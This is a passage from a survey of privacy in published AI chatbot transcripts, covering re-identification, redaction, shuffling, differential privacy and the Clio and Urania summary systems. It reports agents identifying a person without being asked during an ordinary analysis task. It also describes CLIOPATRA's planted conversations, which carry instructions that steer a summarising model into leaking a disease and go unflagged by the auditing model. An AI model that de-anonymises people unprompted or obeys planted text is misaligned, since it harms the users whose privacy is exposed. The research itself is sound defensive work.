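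The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47–48% of the people. An answer counted as correct if any of its proposed names was right, and many of the names were wrong. But when Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high confidence, precision for the six strongest configurations with web search rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without knowing the answers. With web search turned off, three open-weight models still identified 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

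These rates probably overstate the danger to ordinary users. The people in AgentDoxx had all promoted themselves online, and their interviews were written under instructions to include as many of their details as would fit naturally. Results also varied widely by occupation. In their high-confidence answers, the models named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. Masking named entities gave limited protection. Of 143 transcripts that at least one model had already solved, at least one model still solved 85% after masking.

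There is much less evidence from everyday chatbot use. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from an internal group of at most 12 people. A language model selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. They gave all 30 to an agent with web search. The agent combined clues about location, employer, research topic, publications and the timing of events, and named one person. The researchers confirmed that this person belonged to the group. This is stronger evidence that the agent found the right group than that it picked the right member. The researchers could not calculate a success rate because nobody knew how many people had written the 30 conversations.

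Ko and colleagues also found that an agent may identify someone without being asked. They gave models two synthetic tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. An auditor who uses an AI agent to summarise transcripts could likewise learn a user's identity without asking for it.

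### What replies alone still offer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's own words. Pham and colleagues deleted the assistants' replies, the attacks on interviews relied on what the interviewees said, and Lermen and colleagues used forum posts. No one appears to have published an attempt to link conversations, or name their authors, from an assistant's replies alone. This would be simple to test, since WildChat includes the replies.

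In the closest experiment, from *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model saw a question with a personalised answer and had to pick the asker's profile from five. With the paper's privacy method, linkability was only 1.5% higher than when the system shared only the question. But the guessing model always saw the question, and the method was designed to limit leaks, so the result is weak evidence of what ordinary replies reveal on their own.

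Replies usually keep the topic of the prompt. If someone asks about rewiring a 1960s caravan in one conversation and about insuring it in another, the two answers will be as easy to connect as the questions. But replies lose most of the user's habits of wording, and the effect of paraphrasing in the test by Patel and colleagues suggests that those habits help an attacker. Linking conversations from replies is therefore probably harder than from prompts, but nobody has measured by how much.

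However, when the user asks the model to edit a text, the reply may preserve the user's style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) measured how often software that uses surface features of writing could name a text's author before and after an AI rewrite. Before rewriting, the software's accuracy was 81% on blog posts and 91% on news articles. Heavy rewriting reduced it by 38.5 percentage points on blog posts and 10 points on news articles. Correcting only the grammar had much smaller effects, so a corrected cover letter may still sound like its author.

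Language is another clue, since assistants normally answer in the language of the question. Pham and colleagues excluded non-English conversations from their SWE-Chat tests because so few users wrote them that the language alone would reveal the author. If a mostly English release included one Hungarian speaker, that person's conversations would be just as easy to link using only the replies.

Project details appear in the assistant's replies whenever it restates the problem or returns corrected code with its unusual function names. Wen and Li's synthetic interviewer reflects on each answer before asking its next question, so its turns contain part of the evidence about who is being interviewed. If an assistant with stored memories keeps mentioning the same dog or custody hearing, a reader can link replies written months apart, even when the user did not raise the subject again.

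A reply can be linked to a name most directly when its user has published it. Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Story*, found conversations in WildChat in which journalists at two news agencies had asked for articles. They searched the agencies' websites for text similar to the model's drafts and matched the conversations to 111 published articles. In the median case, about 62% of the draft appeared in the article in the same order, and most of the articles came out on the same day or the next.

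The researchers first found these conversations by looking for personal details and place names, so they did not work from replies alone. But they made the match using the drafts, and anyone with only the replies could search the web for the same sentences. One of the journalists had pasted in an entire WhatsApp conversation with a source, including the source's phone number and details of their children's health. When Brigham and colleagues reported their findings, WildChat's creators removed the conversations from the public version, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

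## Redacting transcripts and what redaction misses

A publisher can't take back a dataset once people have copied it, so it has to remove revealing details before release. Redaction ranges from deleting the user's messages to having a model rewrite the whole exchange. Stronger methods hide more but also remove more of what makes a transcript worth reading.

An invented exchange shows what each method does. A user writes, "I'm Nadia Holt, a night porter at Tarn Hill Hospital in Aldermouth. I started lithium on 3 March and my hands shake. Do I have to tell my manager, Colin Reeve?" The assistant replies, "A fine tremor is common in the first weeks on lithium, Nadia. You don't have to tell Colin your diagnosis, but speak to Tarn Hill's occupational health team, since night porters often move patients alone. Have your blood level checked by 10 March, and call your doctor the same day if the shaking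 gets worse or you start vomiting." Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so the medicine's name alone suggests the diagnosis.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deleting Nadia's message removes both surnames, the town and the date she started the medicine. The reply still contains her first name, job, employer, medicine and manager, and anyone who works at the hospital would know who she is.

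Masking software searches text for identifying details and replaces them with labels. Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to find dates and the names of people, organisations and places. After masking, the reply begins, "A fine tremor is common in the first weeks on lithium, [PERSON]. You don't have to tell [PERSON] your diagnosis, but speak to [ORGANISATION]'s occupational health team." A stranger can no longer look Nadia up. But if the hospital supplied the transcripts, her manager may recognise her from just the words "lithium" and "night porters".

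Masking is most reliable for explicit identifiers. *Redakto* (2026), which describes a masking tool, reports reliable results on several kinds of text, with little loss of usefulness in most cases. Performance can be much worse outside the laboratory. *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities* (Chen, 2025) contrasts one system's claim to find 98% of sensitive items with a study of real clinical records in which automated tools found 67%. It also cites evidence that masking tools miss the names of Black, Asian and Pacific Islander people more often than other names.

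Masking can also make a text hard to follow. If both people become [PERSON], a reader cannot tell who should hear about the diagnosis. Consistent placeholders, such as [PERSON 1] for Nadia and [PERSON 2] for Colin, solve this. Fictional names also keep the people distinct, and they read more naturally. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026) describes a public release of business conversations that used fictional names. A trained annotator marked names, products, places and numbers, and automatic searches and Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked for anything the annotator had missed. The team then substituted fictional names and random numbers from similar ranges.

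Dates also need consistent replacements. Moving both of Nadia's dates by the same number of days would hide when she began treatment but keep the week between her first dose and the blood test, which a reader needs to judge the advice. But the consistency should not extend beyond a single conversation, because if [PERSON 1] means Nadia throughout a dataset, the placeholder links all her conversations.

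### Making details vaguer

Generalising replaces a detail with a broader one, so "lithium" becomes "a new medicine" and "night porters" becomes "shift workers". Other details have to change too, because a tremor, a blood-level check and a warning about vomiting still point to lithium.

People find this difficult. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults to rewrite short comments so that a language model could no longer infer a specific fact about the writer, such as where they lived. The participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded 50% of the time. Among the comments in which it found something to change, Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from prompts, succeeded 24% of the time when it used placeholders and 12% when it generalised the details.

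One comment mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the building's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still named Munich. A participant hid the city by writing about a local ghost story and an executed man instead.

In a sample of 124 of the participants' rewrites, generalising worked 67% of the time and paraphrasing 37%. Both figures overstate typical success because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures, but the difference between them is still informative. Paraphrasing, the most common strategy, often changed the wording around a clue but left the clue in place.

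### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A human editor often can't tell which details give a fact away. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, therefore had one model attack the text while another repaired it. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, starts with a list of attributes to hide and repeats three steps:

1. The attacking model reads the current text and tries to infer each attribute on the list.
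2. The rewriting model receives the text and these inferences, then removes or generalises the details behind them.
3. The attacking model reads the new version without seeing the earlier ones. The process stops when it can no longer infer anything on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds.

If the list for Nadia's exchange included health and occupation, the attacker might start with "lithium" and "night porters", and the rewriter would replace both. In the next round, the attacker might still infer lithium from the tremor and the blood test. A third version of the reply could read, "Side effects are common in the first weeks. You don't have to tell your manager your diagnosis, but speak to occupational health if your job is physical. Have the usual follow-up check, and call your doctor the same day if you feel worse." This version hides the medicine and the workplace, but it omits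 the advice that a medical reviewer would want to check.

In tests by Staab and colleagues, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3% after three rounds. They also argued for judging redaction by what an attacker can still infer, not by how much marked text a tool covers. In their example, a writer mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A tool that masks only one of these statements covers half of the marked text, but a reader can still work out the writer's age from the other.

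Later versions keep the loop but change how it runs. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) uses software to learn the rewriting instructions for each task, which people previously wrote by hand. Other work avoids sending private text to an outside company's model, because that is itself a disclosure. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the original loop can ruin a text when small local models run it. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tried to solve this by training a single eight-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite, attack and judge its own work on the user's machine.

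When the training reward penalised only correct guesses by the simulated attacker, the model learned to disguise clues so that this attacker guessed wrong, but a stronger attacker could still read them. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the model to delete the clues instead.

They tested the result on 723 synthetic comments, using GLM-5, a much larger model, as the attacker. It inferred 62% of the attributes from the original comments and 61% after Microsoft's Azure masking tool had processed them. It inferred 37% after an adversarial loop run by Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20% at GRASP's most private setting. That setting preserved less of the comments' meaning, scoring 0.42 compared with 0.76 for the Claude version. The test covered only eight attributes, including age, location, income and occupation. Health was not among them,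 so it is unknown whether GRASP would hide Nadia's lithium.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* presents AURA, a method that extends the list for each transcript. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the person, such as an unusual project. The adversarial loop then finds the passages to hide. A model writes several sets of replacements for those passages only, and the software picks the set that leaks least.

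The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews whose participants they had already identified. Three search agents attacked each redacted version. "Useful content" in the table is the share of links between an interviewee's background and their views that another model could still recover.

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio, a Microsoft tool | 26–40 | 96% |
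| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Adversarial loop, Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, the same eight attributes every time | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, attributes chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 69–76% |

Choosing the attributes separately for each interview made the biggest difference to privacy. In AURA's versions, 95% to 98% of the facts about what the interviewees had said were still recoverable. Most of the lost information was about who the interviewees were. A researcher could still use these transcripts to study what people think of AI, but would have a harder time comparing nurses with engineers.

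Rewriting has done less to prevent linking, since the scrubber that Pham and colleagues tested hardly changed how many users their attack re-identified.

### Reading the question back from the reply

Suppose a publisher masks Nadia's question thoroughly but leaves the reply unchanged. The question now reads, "I'm [PERSON 1], a [JOB] at [ORGANISATION] in [PLACE]. I started [MEDICINE] on [DATE] and my hands shake. Do I have to tell my manager, [PERSON 2]?"

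The reply contains the first names Nadia and Colin, the job of night porter, the hospital name Tarn Hill and the drug lithium. A reader can find the town from the hospital's name. Doctors usually check the blood level about a week after the first dose, so a test due by 10 March suggests that she started around 3 March. Only the surnames are still missing. The labels in the masked question also show the reader what to look for.

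The same thing happens in reverse if the publisher redacts only the reply. Both sides therefore need the same replacements, and someone has to check the whole exchange afterwards. No one appears to have measured how often replies undo the redaction of real questions. The nearest evidence is in *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), where GPT-4.1-nano redacted documents one piece at a time. It removed 55% of the protected information, compared with 64% when it saw each document whole, because some details became revealing only in light of later text. A tool that processes a transcript message by message is likely to have the same problem.

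### How much redaction removes and what it costs

RedacBench tests whether redaction removes what a given policy protects and keeps everything else. It contains 514 real texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron, along with emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State and some student essays. Its 187 policies range from keeping instructors' names confidential to protecting all strategic business information.

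For each text, a model and two human experts listed the individual statements that a reader could infer from it, 8,053 in all. These include implied facts, so if a writer attended a meeting at a company, the list may include that the writer works there. After redaction, GPT-4.1-mini judged which statements a reader could still infer. The table gives the range across the 11 models that did the redaction.

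| Method | Protected statements removed | Other statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| One adversarial rewrite | 47–72% | 49–75% |
| Two adversarial rewrites | 57–81% | 38–65% |

After masking, about half to two-thirds of the protected information could still be inferred. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 80.9% after two rewrites, but kept only 37.6% of the information it wasn't asked to remove. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

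The figures for retained content are probably somewhat too low. Many of the statements name the writer, so replacing a name can make a statement count as lost even when the rest of its meaning is kept. A single rewrite by GPT-4.1 kept 55% of the unprotected statements, but a model that compared the overall meaning of the original and the rewrite rated their similarity at 80 out of 100.

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests 35 models on a narrower task, finding the exact characters to cover. It uses 200 marked-up documents from 11 fields, most of them modelled on real documents. Mandatory items, such as passwords, must be covered. Whether to cover contextual items depends on who will read the document and why. A model's score rises with the share of each mandatory item it covers, and falls when it covers harmless text or only part of a contextual item.

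The best models averaged 0.71 out of 1, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model built for this work, scored 0.58. The benchmark doesn't measure how much private information a reader could infer from the uncovered text. It also presents each document without the surrounding conversation, so it can't show whether a reply reveals what was redacted from a question.

The study's 85 human participants covered mandatory items 89.4% of the time and left harmless text alone 94.1% of the time, but they covered contextual items only 47.7% of the time. Some covered nearly all the contextual items and others almost none. Nadia's job is a contextual item, and two careful editors could disagree about whether to cover it without either being wrong, so a publisher needs a written policy before anyone starts. Many organisations lack one. When Chen sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 British public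 authorities, half replied that they held no formal redaction policy, and only one was using AI tools for the work.

### A defence that makes the attacker refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a way to stop the attacker's model from answering. The first part resembles the adversarial loop, but also gives the rewriter the words that received most of a model's attention and the reasoning an attacker would apply to them. The second part adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the text. A program makes random changes to the suffix and keeps those that make a model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal when someone asks about the writer's attributes.

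The attackers in the main tests were two Llama 2 chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Llama and DeepSeek models, rewriting and the suffix together cut correct inferences from 41–57% to less than 5%. Qwen tended to answer despite the suffix, so the researchers gave it one that steered it towards a wrong answer. That suffix alone cut Qwen's accuracy from 58% to 10%, and adding rewriting cut it to about 5%.

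Searching for a suffix requires the attacker model's token probabilities, so the researchers could use only rewriting against the GPT and Gemini models. These models still inferred 24% to 42% of the attributes correctly, down from 57% to 71%. Even where the suffix worked, an attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would have been right about 13% to 16% of the time.

Such a suffix does little to protect a published file. It does not affect human readers, and anyone who notices an odd string of characters at the end of a text can delete it before asking a model. The main experiments do not include an attacker who does this. If a publisher added a suffix to Nadia's exchange without rewriting it, readers would still see "lithium".

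### Traces outside the visible text

When a user asks a model to take something out of a draft, the model may remove it and then mention what it was. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a revision trace. If Nadia asked for a note to Colin and then wrote, "Leave out the medicine," the assistant might return a note that doesn't mention it, followed by, "I've removed the reference to lithium."

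One study found 26,753 requests for revisions in three collections of public conversations, and 8.8% of the replies contained a trace of the request. In WildChat, the rate was 36.8% when the user had withdrawn something. The study also tested six recent models on 100 writing tasks in which the user withdrew an item. About half of the replies mentioned the edit, and a model that read only the final reply could recover the withdrawn item from about 13% of them.

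Most of this leakage came from the traces. Among 1,239 replies that contained one, the reader recovered the item from 303. Deleting the sentence with the trace reduced this to 24, while deleting another sentence of similar length left it at 293. An automatic filter based on this finding cut recovery to 1.3% in conversations and 3.1% in agent tasks. However, the filter used a list of the withdrawn items, which a publisher would have to compile from the users' messages. A full transcript also usually contains the earlier draft, with the item still in it.

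Documents and software projects keep histories, including tracked changes, comments and old versions, that can contain text no longer visible on the page. Zhang and colleagues describe a developer who pasted an entire conversation into the note accompanying a code change, which made it part of the project's public history. A publisher should export the final text to a new file without the old file's history.

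An agent's log also contains material that nobody wrote as part of the conversation. If Nadia asked an agent to draft the note from her files, the log might include a path such as "/Users/nadia.holt/health/lithium-diary.txt", followed by the whole diary as a tool result. Masking software designed for ordinary sentences can miss a name inside a path. A tool result can also name other people, such as everyone else on the night rota. Unless readers need these fields, deleting them is safer than trying to clean them.

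Some logs also include reasoning fields that look like meaningless characters. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from such fields in public agent logs. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly and proposed fixes. Publishers cannot check what these fields contain, so they should delete them from every log they release.

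### What an overseer loses

A reviewer needs to know the medicine, the start date and the symptoms to judge whether the assistant advised Nadia well. Masking and consistent placeholders can preserve all three, with the dates shifted. Generalising and adversarial rewriting remove them, so a dangerous reply about lithium may look like harmless advice about "a new medicine".

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Jeon and colleagues found that 3.4% of the statements in GPT-4.1's rewrites had no support in the original text. Some of these were only substituted names, but an overseer who saw an unsupported medical statement might blame the assistant for the rewriter's mistake.

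Discarding every message that contains something personal, instead of rewriting it, would remove far too much. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in their collection of ChatGPT histories. The remaining messages would also misrepresent how people use the system, because conversations about health, work and family would be the most likely to disappear.

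*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that conversation logs are so hard to anonymise that their holders must limit what they collect and who can read it, rather than rely on redaction alone. The publisher can securely keep the original records and a key to the placeholders for an overseer. A reviewer who suspects that the advice to [PERSON 1] was dangerous could then ask to see what the medicine was.

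## Shuffling, noise and summaries

Besides redacting records, a publisher can break the connections between them without changing their text, add random noise, or release only summaries of the transcripts. Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof of how much they hide, while others have only withstood the attacks researchers have tried so far.

"Shuffling" can mean mixing the conversations of many users, separating the turns of one conversation, reordering the sentences in a reply, or permuting the numbers inside a model, none of which deletes any content.

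### Mixing the conversations of many users

If a publisher removes all user numbers and shuffles the conversations, the text of each conversation stays the same. A colleague who opens Nadia's exchange about lithium will still recognise her, and prompt reconstruction and attribute inference will work as well as before on any single conversation.

Shuffling conversations prevents a reader from combining those that came from the same person. Suppose Nadia had ten conversations, each with an independent 10% chance of revealing that she is in debt. A reader who has all ten together has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of learning about the debt. If the publisher scatters them among thousands of others, a colleague who recognises her in one conversation can connect only that one to her, so the chance falls to 10%. The colleague may read about the debt in another conversation, but cannot tell whose it is.

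A reader who cannot connect separate conversations also cannot combine the weak cues in them. In the earlier example, one cue raised the probability of a condition from 2% to 29%, and a second raised it to 89%. If each cue is in a different conversation, this reader stays at 29%.

This protection lasts only while readers cannot regroup the conversations by author, and the subject matter often lets them. Pham and colleagues regrouped many mixed conversations this way, though with many errors. If a reader correctly groups four of Nadia's ten conversations, the probability of learning about the debt is 34%, and with all ten it returns to 65%. A wrongly grouped conversation can also attribute a stranger's debt to Nadia. Shuffling therefore protects people who ask about unrelated things better than people who keep returning to one project. It also fails if the file keeps exact times or a placeholder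 that stays the same across conversations.

Shuffling keeps an overseer from seeing anything that develops over several conversations, such as a user's worsening mental health or a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking parts.

### Separating turns and reordering sentences

A publisher can go further by releasing each turn of a conversation as a separate record, so that a workplace mentioned in one turn no longer sits beside a diagnosis mentioned in another. This does not help with Nadia's exchange, where a single reply contains both. Assistants also tend to refer back to what the user said earlier, which helps a reader rejoin the turns. Pham and colleagues matched whole conversations, so their results do not show how often rejoining would succeed. The WildChat conversations in their benchmark average about four turns, so a single turn gives a reader less to match.

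Separating the turns of a conversation makes an overseer's job much harder. If a model refuses a dangerous request and gives in after the user has rephrased it three times, an overseer reading the turns separately may see only a refusal and an answer to a mild question.

Reordering the sentences within a reply protects almost nothing. Mentions of pasteurised cheese and a firm egg yolk suggest pregnancy in either order. A reader can often restore the original order too. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which a language model had to reorder individual tokens that had been shuffled within blocks of 16. Across 602 prompts, the reconstructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.947 to the originals, where 1 is the maximum. High embedding similarity can hide wrong names and numbers, but here the model had the right tokens and could only misplace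 them.

### Permuting a model's internal states

Some companies run AI models on other companies' computers. To hide prompts from the computers' owners, engineers have proposed shuffling the model's activations. The argument for these schemes rests on the number of possible orders, which is about 21 trillion for just 16 items. *PermLLM* (2024), for example, concludes that an attacker has a negligible chance of guessing the right order.

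However, an attacker may not need to guess, because sorting a vector's numbers from smallest to largest gives the same list before and after the shuffle. An attacker who has the model can sort the vectors for known text and look for a match. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes an attack that removes one permutation by sorting and then recovers a second by matching neighbours.

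*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that rebuilds prompts one token at a time. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the model and keeps the one whose activations match those at the first position. It then fixes that token and repeats the search for the next position. A prompt of N tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most V × N trials, compared with Vᴺ for testing every possible prompt. On unpermuted activations, the attack recovered between 99.7% and 100% of 1,000 prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer. Thomas and colleagues report that extended versions work almost as well on permuted activations and break three published schemes, including PermLLM.

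Yi and colleagues attacked KV-Cloak, which protects the activations that a server stores to avoid recomputing them. KV-Cloak applies a fresh permutation to each block of 16 tokens, and secret transformations that stay the same across many requests. The researchers submitted a prompt that repeated a single token. This made all 16 rows of a block identical, so permuting them changed only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds for decoding. The attacker therefore saw 16 different results instead of 21 trillion, and the differences between them exposed the secret transformations.

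The attacker could then undo the transformations in other users' blocks. The attack recovered every token, though not their order, from the complete blocks of 3,000 WildChat prompts. Replacing the secrets cut recovery to 0.4%, but another probe restored it to 100%. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability. Yi and colleagues recommend encrypting the stored activations instead.

Readers of published transcripts do not have activations, so they cannot use these attacks. But the attacks show that a company should not rely on permutation when it gives activations to an outside auditor. Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of added noise, rounding the activations, and randomly dropping some of them. None of these four defences stopped their black-box attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

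### What differential privacy proves

The number of permutations shows only how hard it is to guess. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from a release, whatever the method and whatever else the attacker knows. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a release, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible releases,

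Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any release by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, δ. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Nadia's conversation is in the dataset. After seeing the release, the attacker can be at most 51% sure it is there if ε is 0.04, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 25, the factor is 72 billion, so the proof is still valid but offers no useful protection.

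The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record, which could be a message, a conversation or everything one person wrote. If each record is a conversation and Nadia had ten, the ε that applies to her is ten times the published figure. Differential privacy also does not stop readers from applying a general finding to her. If a release shows that most people who ask about a certain tremor take lithium, a colleague who knows about her tremor can infer that she probably takes it too, whether or not she is in the data.

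Shuffling alone has no finite ε. A shuffled file contains Nadia's conversation if she is in the dataset, so anyone who knows what she wrote can look for it and tell with certainty whether she is.

### What shuffling adds to randomised records

In the shuffle model, each person's device randomises its record before sending it, and a trusted shuffler then removes the names and mixes the records. Suppose the question is whether the user has asked a chatbot about a medical condition. The device sends the true answer with 73% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. The ε before shuffling, written ε₀, is about 1, because 73% is about e times 27%. After shuffling, a reader cannot tell which of the many identical answers came from any particular user.

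Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2021), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, prove how much this helps. If n people each send one record randomised with parameter ε₀, the shuffled collection satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln[1 + (e^ε₀ − 1) ÷ (e^ε₀ + 1) × (8√(e^ε₀ × ln(4/δ)) ÷ √n + 8e^ε₀ ÷ n)]

The bound requires a uniformly random shuffle, an attacker who sees only the shuffled records, and an ε₀ of at most ln(n ÷ (16 ln(2/δ))).

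With 100,000 people, an ε₀ of 1 and a δ of one in a million, ε falls from 1 to about 0.07. The answers remain useful, because an analyst who knows how often devices send a false answer can estimate the number of true yeses with a typical error of about 300. If the devices add less noise, shuffling helps less. With an ε₀ of 6, ε falls to about 1.1, and when ε₀ is above 6.07 this theorem gives no guarantee.

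Text is much harder to randomise than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a device either keeps each word or swaps it for a random one from a vocabulary of 10,000. To keep half the words, it needs an ε of 9.2 for each word. These values add up, so a 45-word message has a total ε of about 414. To bring the total down to 6, the device could keep only about one word in 9,000.

### Private rewriting and synthetic transcripts

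Practical methods for private rewriting avoid this problem by weakening the privacy guarantee. *DeepInvert* (2026) notes that methods which substitute tokens usually rely on a relaxed or informal version of differential privacy, in which similar tokens are more likely replacements. Such a guarantee mainly hides which of several similar words the writer chose, so a reader may still learn the subject. It often applies to each word separately and weakens as the message gets longer. These methods can do poorly on both privacy and usefulness, as DP-MLM did when Pham and colleagues tested it on programmers' conversations.

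A publisher could instead train a model on the real transcripts and release only transcripts that the model generates. To make this differentially private, the training software limits how much each transcript can change the model at each step and adds noise to the change. The resulting privacy guarantee covers one training example, usually a message or a conversation, and nothing done later with the model's output can weaken it. Without the noise there is no guarantee, and language models can reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so synthetic transcripts are not necessarily private.

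Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, generated user instructions in this way. Models trained on them performed about as well as models trained on real instructions. This is useful to developers who need training data, but it doesn't solve an overseer's problem, because a synthetic transcript in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about lithium is no evidence that the assistant ever gave that advice.

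### Clio: summaries without a formal guarantee

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, releases descriptions of groups of conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again with instructions to leave out private information, and a final model removes any description that still contains it.

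Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to rich text descriptions, so Clio has no ε. They tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In their own privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no cluster description contained private information.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. If Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention these details. If the planted conversations form a cluster of their own, Clio publishes it only when the target's conversation joins them. The planted text also contains instructions that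 lead the summarising model to write out the disease.

The researchers mixed each of 100 synthetic targets separately into 1,000 WildChat conversations. With Qwen models running Clio, an attacker who answered only when confident named a disease for 65 targets and was right about 64 of them. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17 targets and was right every time. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the target was among 100,000 conversations, the attack still worked on 2% of targets with Claude. In one test, the attack extracted the disease from 163 clusters, but the auditing model that does the final check flagged none of them and gave its highest privacy rating to more than half.

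Anthropic's real releases are harder to attack. In August 2026 it published cluster descriptions from studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR, each based on about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

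The appendix treats planted conversations as impractical because Anthropic samples from a very large volume of traffic and does not reveal the sampling period until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test this kind of attack. Sampling makes it hard to expose a particular person. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. But this protection comes from how Anthropic runs its studies, so another company that used the same software on all of its conversations, or announced the dates in advance, would not have it.

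Withheld counts can also leak. The appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. A reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if Anthropic withheld that figure.

### Urania: summaries with a proof

Liu and colleagues designed Urania to do a similar job with differential privacy. Urania adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and when it counts the conversations in each. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations. An attacker who plants a conversation can therefore add at most five words from the list.

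The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so a person with many conversations gets weaker protection. Liu and colleagues measured the usefulness of Urania's summaries by how many topics from a version of Clio without formal privacy also appeared in them. The totals below add up the ε of each step.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
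| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. But a model that compared individual summaries rated the private ones better 62% to 70% of the time. A reader who judges a release by the quality of its summaries could easily overlook that most of the topics are missing.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a worst-case version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of diseases. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. At an ε of 50, between 58% and 100% were right. The proof allows almost any leak at that ε, so this result does not contradict it.

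Google has since used Urania with much stricter privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. Random sampling probably accounts for much of the reduction in ε. If each conversation has a one in 1,000 chance of selection, an analysis with an ε of 3.7 has an ε of about 0.04 overall, provided nobody knows which conversations Google selected. The study still produced about 800 clusters, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used.

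Such proofs are still uncommon. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods, including Urania, that guarantee strict differential privacy, and leaves out others mostly because they don't.

### The rare incidents that disappear

Summaries are good at showing common patterns. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that no single conversation would have revealed. The accounts were generating spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them.

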